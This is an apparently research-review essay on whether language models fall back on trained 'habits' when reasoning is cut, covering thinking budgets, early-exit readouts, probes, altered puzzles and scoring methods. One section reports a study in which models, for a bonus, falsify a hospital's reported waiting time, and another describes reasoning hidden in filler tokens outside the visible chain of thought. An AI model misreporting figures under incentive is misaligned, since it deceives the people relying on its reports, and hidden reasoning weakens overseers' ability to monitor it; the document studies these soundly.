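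"Thinking budget" sometimes means a minimum. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) inserted the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped before reaching the target. On competition maths, Qwen3-8B scored 63% with a minimum of 6,000 tokens, 53% with 10,000 and 73% with 20,000. Forcing a model to continue does not steadily improve its answers, so it is better to set the largest budget at the point where the model stops naturally.

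### Reading an answer from an intermediate layer

Experimenters can also cut the network's depth. In an early exit, they read an answer from an intermediate layer and skip the remaining ones. The method requires access to the network's internal states, so it is mostly limited to models whose weights are public.

For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. The two models in *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) use lists of 1,536 and 3,584 numbers. Each layer updates the state, drawing on the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network rescales the state and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The simplest early exit applies these final steps to the hidden state *h* after an earlier layer ℓ:

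scores = W × norm(*h*_ℓ)

Here W is the matrix and norm is the rescaling. Training fitted W to states from the last layer, but an earlier layer may hold the same information in a different form, so W may turn a state that contains the answer into nonsense.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, trace this simple readout to 2020 and describe a correction that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, the tuned lens. It learns a separate adjustment for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a list of numbers *b*:

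scores = W × norm(A_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ)

Training adjusts A and *b* so that the resulting probabilities match the last layer's as closely as possible. The simple readout gives what the network would output without its later layers. The tuned readout estimates the last layer's output from the information present so far, including information the network could not yet have used in an answer. If the tuned readout gives the new response at a layer where the simple one gives the old response, the network may have already computed the new response but not yet converted it into a usable form.

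The simple readout seems to work poorly in many recent models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models exit early whenever an intermediate output was similar enough to the final one. They measured how much computation each model could skip while losing no more than about 5 points of accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, the 2023 model Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on average, and the newer Llama3-8B only 0.2%. Newer models don't always skip less, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could skip 7.3%. In most of the models, intermediate outputs resembled the final one only near the last layer.

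The loss of accuracy is acceptable in a habit test because the experimenter is looking for answers that later layers would change. But if an early layer cannot correctly answer questions where the old rule still applies, its errors on the changed questions may be noise, so they are not evidence of a habit.

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to track such provisional answers across the layers of four models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early guesses. The researchers explain that the first layers have little information from the rest of the text, so a common word is the best available guess.

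On multiple-choice questions, the models first moved the permitted answers to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and then chose between them. To test this without the lens, the researchers took the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the letters when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

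The models had default answers before the final layer. On average, Pythia-6.9B favoured "positive" until the last layer in the sentiment task, and its middle layers favoured option A in the multiple-choice questions. An old response that is a common word or the first option could therefore appear at an early layer even if the model had not learned it as a habit. Shuffling the labels removes the advantage of a particular letter, and testing a copy of the model that was not trained on the old rule shows any other defaults.

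Early exits are simplest to use for answers that are one token long. In a longer answer, each token lacks internal states for the layers it skipped, and later tokens may need those states. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes the usual workaround, copying a state from the exit layer into the skipped layers. That may work well enough for saving money, but it adds another possible source of errors to an experiment. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by limiting itself to answers such as a letter or yes/no. It also compares its method with the simple readout at the same layer, which helps distinguish a poor readout from a missing answer.

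The rule for choosing the exit layer also matters. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) has the model exit at the first layer where its most likely answer among the permitted labels passes a confidence threshold. This saves computation on easy questions but makes a poor test for habits, because the amount of computation depends on the model's confidence. A strong old response might trigger an early exit on the very questions where it is wrong. Reading the model's answer to every question at the same set of layers avoids this problem.

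### A procedure for varying the budget

For most purposes, the best method is to cap the number of reasoning tokens and then force an answer. The researcher first lets the model reason without a cap on a separate set of questions and records how many tokens it uses. If it typically uses about 600, suitable budgets might be 0, 32, 128, 256 and 512 tokens, plus an uncapped condition. Most budgets should be well below the usual length, because larger ones will cut few runs short.

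The template, weights and sampling settings should stay the same in every condition. For the zero budget, the program closes the reasoning block immediately, so the researcher doesn't need to switch modes. The prompt should not mention time or length. In every condition, including natural stopping, the reasoning should end with the same closing marker and the answer should start with the same opening. The opening may still lower accuracy, but it will be present at every budget.

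Four labelled options in random order work well as an answer format. One is the old response, one is the new response, and two are wrong under both rules, like the extra keys in Hardwick's experiment. The program should accept only a single label, so that the model cannot continue reasoning in its answer.

For every response, the researcher should record the cap, the number of reasoning tokens the model used, whether it reached the cap, and whether it gave a valid label. A researcher who reads probabilities should also record the total probability of the four labels. If the cut worked, these records should show that token use differs clearly between budgets, that nearly all responses are valid, and that the model still answers questions with an unchanged rule better than chance, except perhaps at the smallest budgets.

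The main comparison should be between different budgets on the same questions. Comparing long and short runs within a single budget would mix the effect of deliberation with the effect of difficulty, because models tend to write more on harder questions. Even a well-controlled change in budget alters both the number of tokens and their content, and separating the two requires a further control with meaningless filler tokens.

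## What language models do with a changed rule when reasoning is cut

If a language model's old responses are habits that reasoning overrides, cutting its reasoning should bring them back. Several experiments come close to testing this prediction, and the most direct results go against it.

In February 2026, people began sharing a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested models on 100 everyday choices with similar unstated constraints. Each question has an Active version, in which the constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which it doesn't. An overlapping team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives an example without the constraint in *The Model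 Says Walk*, where someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can therefore walk.

Li, Krishnan and Padman measured bias as accuracy on the Active questions minus accuracy on the Removed ones. A model that always drives scores 1, and a model that gets every question right scores 0. They first tested the models with an ordinary prompt, then tested four of them in thinking mode with budgets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens:

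| Model | Bias, ordinary prompt | Bias, thinking mode | Removed accuracy, ordinary prompt | Removed accuracy, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.83–0.89 | 60% | 4% or less |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.57–0.64 | 79% | 17–22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.13 | 0.64–0.65 | 78% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.64–0.67 | 76% | 17–20% |

Thinking mode made the bias much stronger in all four models, while the size of the budget made little difference. The researchers report that the budget had an effect of 0.05 or less, but their detailed results show a range of up to 0.07.

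These results contradict the prediction that "it's close, so walk" is a habit that reasoning overrides. Thinking hardly changed the models' accuracy on the Active questions, which it should have improved. It also made them far more likely to drive for no reason when the constraint no longer applied, though it should have helped them notice the change. Driving was the cautious answer, so the models were not returning to a quick response.

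### Doubts about the car-wash result

The budget comparison is weaker than it looks because only Gemini received four different budgets. Claude's minimum was 1,024 tokens, so its two smallest budgets were the same. The researchers had to convert GPT-5.4's budgets into three effort levels, and DeepSeek-R1 had no budget setting. Even Gemini may have finished thinking about such short questions before reaching most of the caps.

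DeepSeek-R1's results also cast doubt on the effect of thinking. The model writes out its reasoning by default, so it presumably reasoned under the ordinary prompt too. Yet its accuracy on the Removed questions fell from 76% under that prompt to 20% or less in the thinking experiment, so something other than thinking probably changed.

Grading errors are one possible explanation, since a language model graded every answer in the study. Li, Zhang and colleagues later told GPT-5.4 which constraint an Active question was testing and had it grade answers to the Removed version as well. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. A similar error would explain the thinking results, though that is a guess. The results contain at least one mistake, because the published accuracy of −2% for Claude at the largest budget is impossible.

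The scenarios, which came from an older benchmark, were also a problem because only 4 of the 100 pairs the team audited differed by a minimal edit. The team therefore wrote 100 new pairs in which a small change, such as replacing "couch" with "lamp", reversed the right choice. Five people rated each version. The models picked one of two labelled options, and a program read their choices without a judge.

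In the earlier study, an instruction to think step by step lowered accuracy on the Removed questions by 40 to 64 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. With the new pairs, the same kind of instruction changed these models' ability to distinguish the two versions by at most about 1 point. DeepSeek-R1, with its usual reasoning, chose the cautious option in 12% of its answers to the Removed questions instead of about 80%.

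The ten models still showed some bias, choosing the cautious option unnecessarily in 12% to 39% of their answers, compared with 10% for the human raters. The new study removes most of the reason to believe that reasoning causes this bias. It doesn't show what effect reasoning does have, because it did not vary reasoning budgets, and a step-by-step instruction doesn't control how much a model reasons.

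### Altered problems that get harder with more reasoning

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence against the simple prediction in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered well-known problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One was the Fibonacci puzzle, in which the solver calculates how many rabbits there will be if each pair keeps breeding. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model nevertheless treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth.

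The set contains 84 maths problems and 80 puzzles, and the researchers ran four models on it with thinking on and off. On the puzzles, thinking lowered accuracy from 68% to 37% in Qwen3-32B, from 65% to 38% in the larger Qwen3-235B, and from 73% to 53% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. On the maths problems, thinking lowered accuracy by 14 to 30 points in the two Qwen models and by 2 to 6 points in the other two, where the drops could be due to chance. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the test compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

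The researchers also capped Qwen3-32B's thinking and forced it to answer. They used altered problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and from MATH500, a standard set of maths problems. They also gave the model original problems from both sources under the same caps:

| Cap on thinking tokens (AIME / MATH500) | AIME, altered | AIME, original | MATH500, altered | MATH500, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
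| 2,000 / 2,000 | 51% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 6,000 / 4,000 | 40% | 50% | 36% | 77% |
| 10,000 / 6,000 | 36% | 57% | 34% | 81% |
| No cap | 30% | 73% | 31% | 86% |

With more thinking, the model got better at the original problems and worse at the altered ones, whereas Hardwick's participants got better at the changed symbols when they had more time. The original problems serve as a control, and the model's improvement on them shows that longer reasoning was not harmful in general.

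The researchers also used another language model to judge, from the first 15 paragraphs of the model's reasoning, whether it had recognized the altered condition. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B recognized the condition in 96% of its puzzle runs but solved the puzzle in only 38% of those runs. With thinking off, it recognized the condition in 84% of runs and solved the puzzle in 74% of those.

One reason is that the models treated strange conditions as typing or translation errors and solved a corrected version of the problem. When the researchers added a note that the question had no such errors, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the note's wording. The gain is small compared with the uncertainty, and accuracy was still lower than with a 2,000-token cap.

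Jang and colleagues measured the share of paragraphs in the reasoning that were closer in meaning to the original solution than to the new one. In reasoning models, this share tended to grow over the course of runs that ended in a wrong answer. That fits a gradual return to the familiar solution, but a paragraph that mentions the familiar solution only to reject it would also count. Jang and colleagues do not report how often a wrong answer was the answer to the original problem, so their experiment doesn't give a rate of old responses.

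Two details of the method could also affect the size of the result. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so a few that happened to confuse the models could have a large effect. The researchers also ended the capped reasoning with Qwen's stop phrase about limited time, which might itself encourage simpler answers. Neither detail would easily explain why performance on the original problems moved in the opposite direction.

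### Whether familiarity causes the errors

A model might fail an altered puzzle because it recognises the original or because it is bad at that kind of question. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by changing a puzzle's setting while keeping its logic.

They started with 97 famous puzzles and changed each one to make it trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some work. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they easily can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. A third version replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams when they meet, and two of the groups are the same size.

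Human annotators counted how often a model got a trivial version of a puzzle wrong and gave almost exactly the solution to the original. This is the closest measure in these studies to a count of old responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking made this error on 14 of the 97 puzzles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made it on 40. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made it on 22.

The researchers then compared nine models on 64 puzzles that also had a version with a new setting. Every model did better with the new setting, so recognising the original puzzle was part of the problem.

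However, familiarity doesn't seem to explain why one of the reasoning models did worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53% of the trivial puzzles in their familiar wording and 70% in the new setting, while its reasoning counterpart, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, solved 36% and 48%. The reasoning model was 17 points worse with the familiar wording and 22 points worse in the new setting, so it was worse at easy puzzles in both. Because these are two different models, not one model tested with and without reasoning, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of thinking itself. Jang and colleagues did not include versions with a new setting, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm from long reasoning came from recalling the old solution and how much from overcomplicating easy problems.

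*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the errors come from training. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday and there is no trick. Nine models averaged 85% on 30 original riddles and 51% on the altered ones. A hundred people with no time limit averaged 51% on the originals and 81% on the altered ones.

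The researchers measured how well a model had memorised a riddle by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This resembles the effect of practice on Hardwick's participants, although here the researchers observed the amount of training instead of controlling it.

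They did not compare the models with thinking on and off. They report that none of the models used a thinking mode, but they left most models on default settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro always has at least a small thinking budget. The results also don't show exactly how often the models gave the old response. Most wrong answers to the altered riddles used an inventive trick, but not necessarily the one from the original riddle.

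All these altered problems are easy once someone takes the question literally, but other rule changes require calculation. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports tests of small models, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, on arithmetic in an unusual number base. In base 7, for example, 6 + 3 is 12, because nine is one seven and two ones. The models often reasoned too little when they needed to work carefully.

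The researchers did not vary the models' reasoning budgets, but more reasoning could help with a question like this and hurt with the one about infertile rabbits. If so, the difference in performance between small and large budgets would depend partly on how hard the new rule is to apply. A model with a small budget might answer 9 because of a strong habit, or because it didn't have enough budget to convert the number.

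### Information that a model has and does not use

In Hardwick's model of human habits, people give the old response because the new one is not ready yet. A language model might instead have the necessary information and still give the wrong response. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the model's hidden state.

Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes to tell Active questions from Removed ones. The best probes were right 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. However, the strength of the signal correlated only weakly with how much the model preferred the correct answer, at 0.13 and 0.22. The researchers conclude that the models represent the constraint but often fail to use it in their decisions.

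The researchers then tested whether the information could change a decision. They copied the hidden state from a version of each question that stated the constraint outright into the model as it processed the Active version. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average log-odds of the correct answer from 1.4 to 7.8, or from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. The same procedure had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, but it changed only one layer at one position in the text, so the model could still have used information from other layers or positions.

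The probes may have relied partly on differences in wording rather than on the constraint, since the two versions in the older benchmark differed in length by about 10 words on average. Repeating the test with the new minimal pairs would show how much of the probes' accuracy depends on these differences.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found a way to measure how much the constraint affects a model's immediate answer. They added "Final:" after the prompt and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive", which left no room for written reasoning. They did this for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a car wash and for a coffee shop, where there is no constraint. If s is the log-odds of walking, the results at a given distance approximately follow

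s(car wash) = s(coffee shop) + δ

where δ is the effect of the constraint. In all seven models tested, δ was negative, between −2.0 and −10.1, so the need for the car always made driving more likely. But six of the models preferred walking so strongly at short distances that they still chose it at 100 metres. They switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because it had only a weak preference for walking. Its log-odds of walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away were 0.9, and a δ of −2.5 lowered them to −1.6, or about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

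The fast policy in these models therefore gives the constraint some weight, but often too little to change the answer. GPT-OSS-20B was one of the seven models, which makes it less likely that its knowledge of the constraint has no effect on its decisions.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in agents that take a sequence of actions. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate a 5 × 5 grid, seeing only the neighbouring squares but keeping a record of what they had already seen. They also had to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agents often alternated between the same two actions. Qwen2.5-7B did this at least once in 81% of its grid attempts.

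The researchers trained probes to identify the best available action. In the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong on 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, while the reverse happened on less than 2%. In the shop, where the probe compared pairs of products, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the agent was right in 8% to 13%.

A probe might succeed even if the agent hadn't worked out the best action. The hidden state contains the map so far, and a probe trained on the correct answers might learn to combine details of the map in a way the agent never does. When Luo and colleagues altered the hidden state in the direction the probe used, the agent's choices changed only slightly and inconsistently. A different alteration, based on how the hidden state normally varies when one action is better than another, had a more reliable effect. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's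 average reward in the shop from 0.36 to 0.45.

This is good evidence that the hidden state contains information that could improve the agents' choices. It isn't evidence of a habit, because the goal did not change and nobody had trained the agents to go back and forth. The researchers also did not vary how much the agents reasoned. But it shows why a wrong answer on a small reasoning budget doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked time to work out the right one.

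### Which studies meet the conditions for a habit

None of these studies shows all three things needed to infer a habit: that training produced the old response, that the model knows the revised objective, and that the old response returns when deliberation is limited.

| Study | Did training produce the old response? | Did the model know the new condition? | What happened with less reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
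| Li, Krishnan and Padman | Not tested | Unstated in the question, but probes suggest so in two models | Less bias, but with poor controls |
| Jang and colleagues | Likely, but not measured | Usually, judging by its reasoning | More correct answers to altered problems |
| Malek and colleagues | Likely, since a new setting helped | Stated in the question, but not checked | Not tested within one model |
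| Fascendini and colleagues | Likely, since memorised riddles caused more errors | Stated in the question, but not checked | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | No | No condition changed | Not tested |

Jang and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, but their result is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning suppressed a habit. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a new task partway through an old one, and they provide the best evidence that training produced the old action. However, that evidence comes from varying the amount of training rather than the amount of reasoning.

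### What a full test would involve

None of these experiments trains a language model on one mapping, tells it a new one and then varies its reasoning budget. A researcher could run this experiment on any reasoning model with public weights.

The researcher would invent 40 words and assign one of four labels to each. They would train the model on 20 of the words thousands of times, and on the other 20 only until it reliably gave the right labels. Training one model on both sets would be like testing the same people after long and short practice, as Hardwick did. Any general damage from the extra training would affect both sets, so it would not be mistaken for a habit. The researcher would also train several copies of the model, each with different words in the heavily practised set, to rule out word difficulty as an explanation.

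The model would have to answer immediately in training, so that it learned to apply the mapping without reasoning first. The researcher would also mix in ordinary reasoning problems, since a model trained only to answer immediately might stop reasoning even when allowed to.

For the test, the prompt would give new labels for half of the words in each set. The researcher would first confirm that the model gave the new labels with a full reasoning budget, then cap its reasoning at several lengths and force an answer at each one.

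The new rule would need to come in two forms. In one, the prompt would list the new labels. The model may then be able to copy the right one without reasoning, in which case a small reasoning budget would have no effect. In the other, the model would have to work out the new label, for example by moving one place along the list of labels if the word has an even number of letters. Performance on the lightly practised words would then show how many errors came from the difficulty of the rule.

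If the model has a habit, then with a small budget it should give the old label more often than the two labels that were always wrong. This excess should be larger for the heavily practised words and should shrink as the budget grows. If it is the same for both sets of words, extra practice made no difference, and the new rule may just take time to apply. If the model gives the old label more often with a larger budget, as Jang's results suggest it might, the practised response is returning during the reasoning, and a test of only fast answers would miss it.

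## Scoring the gap and ruling out other explanations

An experiment with four labels produces counts of old, new and other answers at each budget. Less deliberation makes mistakes of every kind more common, so the score has to show whether the mistakes are disproportionately the old response.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers questions with a changed rule by choosing one of four labels, two of which are wrong under both rules. This table gives invented results for that model and for a second one, which has no habit and simply guesses when it hasn't worked out the answer:

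| Model and budget | Old | New | Each of the other two | Excess of old responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, small budget | 50% | 30% | 10% | 40 points |
| Habit, large budget | 5% | 93% | 1% | 4 points |
| Guessing, small budget | 23.3% | 30% | 23.3% | 0 points |
| Guessing, large budget | 2.3% | 93% | 2.3% | 0 points |

The last column is

excess = P(old) − average of P(each other wrong answer).

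In the first model, the excess falls from 40 points to 4, a gap of 36. The guessing model is as accurate as the first at each budget but never has any excess. The plain budget gap, which counts only old responses, is 45 points for the first model and 21 for the guessing model, so it would suggest that the guessing model has a moderate habit when it has none.

The next step is to subtract the gap for a comparison model that never trained on the old rule. With the small budget, this model might give the old response 26% of the time, the new one 34%, and each of the others 20%, an excess of 6 points for the old response. With the large budget, the figures might be 4%, 92% and 2%, an excess of 2 points. The comparison model's gap is then 6 − 2 = 4 points, which leaves 36 − 4 = 32 points to attribute to training on the old rule.

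To calculate the uncertainty, a researcher can score each old response as 1, each other wrong answer as −½ and each new response as 0. The average score is the excess. If both models answer 200 questions once at each budget and the answers are independent, the standard error of the final figure is about 6.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 45. Asking 20 questions ten times each would give a less certain result, because a question that produces the old response once will probably do so again. In that case, the researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single answers.

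The excess depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes. In the example, the old response makes up 71% of the first model's mistakes at both budgets (50 out of 70 and 5 out of 7), compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Deliberation reduced every kind of mistake by 90%, so its effect was not specific to the old response.

A constant share of old responses among mistakes is not evidence against a habit. In the earlier illustration of Hardwick's model, the old response makes up about 85% of mistakes at 450 milliseconds and nearly all mistakes at 700, because the old response is almost always ready by then. Both measures are worth reporting, since the share shows whether mistakes concentrate on the old response and the excess shows how often this affects behaviour.

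### Why two options are not enough

With only two options, every mistake is the old response, so there are no other mistakes to compare it with, and the scores can't separate habit from guessing. One model might reliably give the new answer to 40% of the questions and choose at random on the rest, while another gives the old response out of habit to 30% and answers the rest correctly. Both would average 70% correct answers and 30% old responses.

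With four options, the guessing model would give each wrong answer 15% of the time, while the habitual model would still give the old response 30% of the time and never choose the other two wrong answers. A two-option test can rule out guessing only if the old response appears more than half the time, so it would miss many habits.

Rafei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their remapping test, which used two options to match their devaluation test. Their Habit Index doesn't solve the problem, because it compares old responses with correct responses to unchanged items, not with other mistakes.

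In the devaluation test, people could wrongly press either key, so their mistakes could be compared. The excess of presses on the trained key grew with preparation time. If deliberation were suppressing a habit, that excess should have shrunk.

### Unchanged items and an untrained comparison

Unchanged items show whether the budget is large enough for a person or model to recognise the question and choose an answer. If a model gets 90% of them right with a small budget, its mistakes on changed items probably don't come from failing to read the question. If it gets only 25% right, the budget is too small to reveal anything about habits. With the large budget, unchanged items also show whether the model has started applying the new rule where it shouldn't.

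However, unchanged items are a biased baseline because the old response is still correct for them. A habit therefore raises accuracy on these items while lowering it on changed ones. Hardwick and colleagues found that after four days of practice, people needed 155 milliseconds longer to respond accurately to the swapped symbols than to the unchanged ones. After minimal practice, the delay was 33 milliseconds, which could be chance. The longer delay after four days need not come from old responses interfering, because practice also made people faster at the unchanged symbols. Comparing old responses with other mistakes on the same changed items avoids this problem.

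Comparing the results with those after little or no training rules out preferences unrelated to practice. In Hardwick's model, for example, people who are guessing can favour the two keys that the experimenters swapped. For a swapped symbol, those keys are the old response and the new one. If people guess each of them 30% of the time and each of the other keys 20% of the time, the old response has an excess of 10 points without any habit. A language model might similarly favour labels that the new rule mentions.

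The comparison model therefore has to receive the same prompt, including any mention of the old rule. A model with no training on the old rule shows which labels the prompt and format favour. A model lightly trained on the old rule also shows how often a model confuses two rules it knows, which makes it a stricter test of whether extensive practice matters.

The comparison is easiest to interpret when both models have similar accuracy with the small budget. A comparison model that is right 95% of the time can have an excess of at most 5 points, however strongly its mistakes favour the old response, so subtracting that excess would remove too little. A researcher could reduce that model's budget until its accuracy matches the other model's.

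### Filler text of the same length

A larger reasoning budget gives a language model both more computation and more relevant text. To help separate the two, the researcher replaces the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens unrelated to the question, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300.

If the excess of old responses is 40 points with no extra tokens, 25 with filler and 4 with reasoning, then extra tokens alone account for 15 points of the improvement, and the content of the reasoning accounts for the other 21. Without the filler condition, the researcher might attribute all 36 points to the content of the reasoning.

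A model can still deliberate while processing filler, though. An early test found that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes later work by Greenblatt in which recent models did benefit. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require three linked steps rose from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own experiments, accuracy improved as the filler got longer, then declined when it was very long. When the researchers transplanted the network's stored information about the filler from one question to another, they found it was specific to the original question, so the network had apparently used the filler positions to work on the problem.

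*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that the benefit of filler depended on its kind and on whether the prompt included solved examples, based on tests of 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B. With ten examples and no filler, Qwen3.5-397B had an accuracy of 90.6%. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, but adding lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. The researchers think some fillers change which task the model performs, rather than just giving it room to compute.

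A list of fruits would be a misleading control in a habit test because almost any reasoning would look helpful by comparison. It is safer to use at least two kinds of filler, check that the model still answers unchanged questions normally, and include a condition with no extra tokens.

### Matched items without the conflict

Reasoning can also change a model's answers generally, for example by making it more cautious. If the old response is the less cautious option, it will become rarer with reasoning even if the model has no habit. Matched items remove the conflict but are otherwise as similar as possible, so they show how much reasoning changes the answers without it.

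*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) has a good example of this control. The study tests whether models break rules when they have an incentive to do so. It doesn't test habits, because no one trained the models on a response and then changed the rule. In one scenario, the model plays Dana, who reports waiting times at a hospital. The average wait is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model can report 38 minutes, report 29 or ask for an extension. A matched version replaces the sentences about the bonus and the jobs with mundane ones and keeps the same options.

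The study measured how reasoning affected the probability of choosing the option that broke the rule. The models had up to 512 tokens to reason about what was at stake and then had to answer. In the filler condition, they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Because the token limit often cut the reasoning short, a further condition cut the restatement short as well. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from the research institute Ai2, finished reasoning in 8% of runs, while Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished in 90%.

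| Comparison | Change in rule-breaking, OLMo-3 | Change in rule-breaking, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning instead of restatement | −7.7 points | −35.0 points |
| Reasoning instead of shortened restatement | −11.2 points | −32.0 points |
| Shortened instead of full restatement | +3.4 points | −3.0 points |
| Reasoning instead of restatement, incentive removed | −5.2 points | −20.8 points |

Cutting the restatement short made OLMo-3 break the rule more often, even though the restatement contained no reasoning. Comparing the model's interrupted reasoning only with full restatements therefore understated the benefit of reasoning. Shortening the restatement had no clear effect on Llama-3.1.

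The matched scenarios without an incentive change the interpretation more. Reasoning reduced rule-breaking in these too, by more than half as much as in the scenarios with an incentive. Without this comparison, a researcher might have attributed Llama-3.1's whole 35-point drop in rule-breaking to resisting the incentive.

Whether reasoning had any additional effect under pressure depends on the measure. In Llama-3.1, reasoning reduced rule-breaking by 14.3 percentage points more with the incentive than without it. But the reported ratios imply that rule-breaking fell from about 50% to 15% with the incentive and from about 31% to 10% without it, so roughly a third remained in both cases. OLMo-3 shows the same pattern, with a little under three-quarters remaining in both cases.

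A single proportional reduction would therefore explain the results for both models. Reblitz-Richardson reports adding this analysis after seeing the data. The analysis does not rule out an effect specific to the incentive, which could account for up to about a third of the total reduction in OLMo-3 and two-fifths in Llama-3.1. The same ambiguity could arise in a habit test if the trained model and its comparison have different error rates at the small budget. The researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results and report the error rates alongside it.

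Another condition in the study tested whether reasoning worked partly as a reminder. OLMo-3 restated the situation as before, but the text began with a sentence naming the rule at stake. This alone reduced rule-breaking by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning, though the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. In a habit test, reasoning might also help because the model repeats the new rule just before answering. Testing filler that begins with the new rule would show how much of the improvement comes from repeating the rule.

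The study also checked that its test could detect rule-breaking. When a system prompt told each model to break the rule, the probability that it did so rose by 50 to 62 percentage points. A researcher who finds no habit could run a similar check by giving the model a small budget and telling it to answer by the old rule. If old responses hardly increase, the test could not have detected a habit.

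How researchers select scenarios can also create an apparent effect. When the study looked only at scenarios where Tulu 3, another Ai2 model, tended to break the rule, the incentive seemed to widen the gap between the model's actions and its judgments by 5.1 points. But selecting incentive-free scenarios the same way produced an effect just as large, and subtracting it left −0.4 points. A habit test has the same problem if researchers keep only the questions that produced an old response under a small budget.

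### Several budgets instead of two

Comparing only two budgets can miss a habit, because old responses may be most common at an intermediate budget, as they were after four days of practice in Hardwick's experiment.

Comparisons between models also depend on the budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models with seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On grade-school maths, Llama-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS-20B 62% to 49% at 256 tokens but lost 78% to 95% at 4,096. Some such reversals come from unfinished answers, because a model that writes more reaches a small cap sooner. On competition maths at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest overall score, but Qwen3-32B did best on the questions that all four models finished. A claim that one model is more habitual than another should therefore state the budget and hold at several budgets.

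The researchers also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with one budget and wrongly with a larger one. In the smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this happened on 25.8% of 198 graduate-level science questions, or 19.1% excluding unfinished answers. They conclude that the extra reasoning led the model to the wrong answers. Few questions showed this pattern in more than one model, so removing a set of problem questions would not solve the problem.

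I think these changes more likely come from small differences between runs than from extra reasoning, especially as the smallest model ran on services from three providers. The cap only cut off the models' output, and the prompts did not mention it. The researchers had also chosen settings meant to make a model produce the same text every time, so an answer that finished within 512 tokens should have been identical with a cap of 1,024. Running the models several times at the same budget would show how often answers change because of these differences alone.

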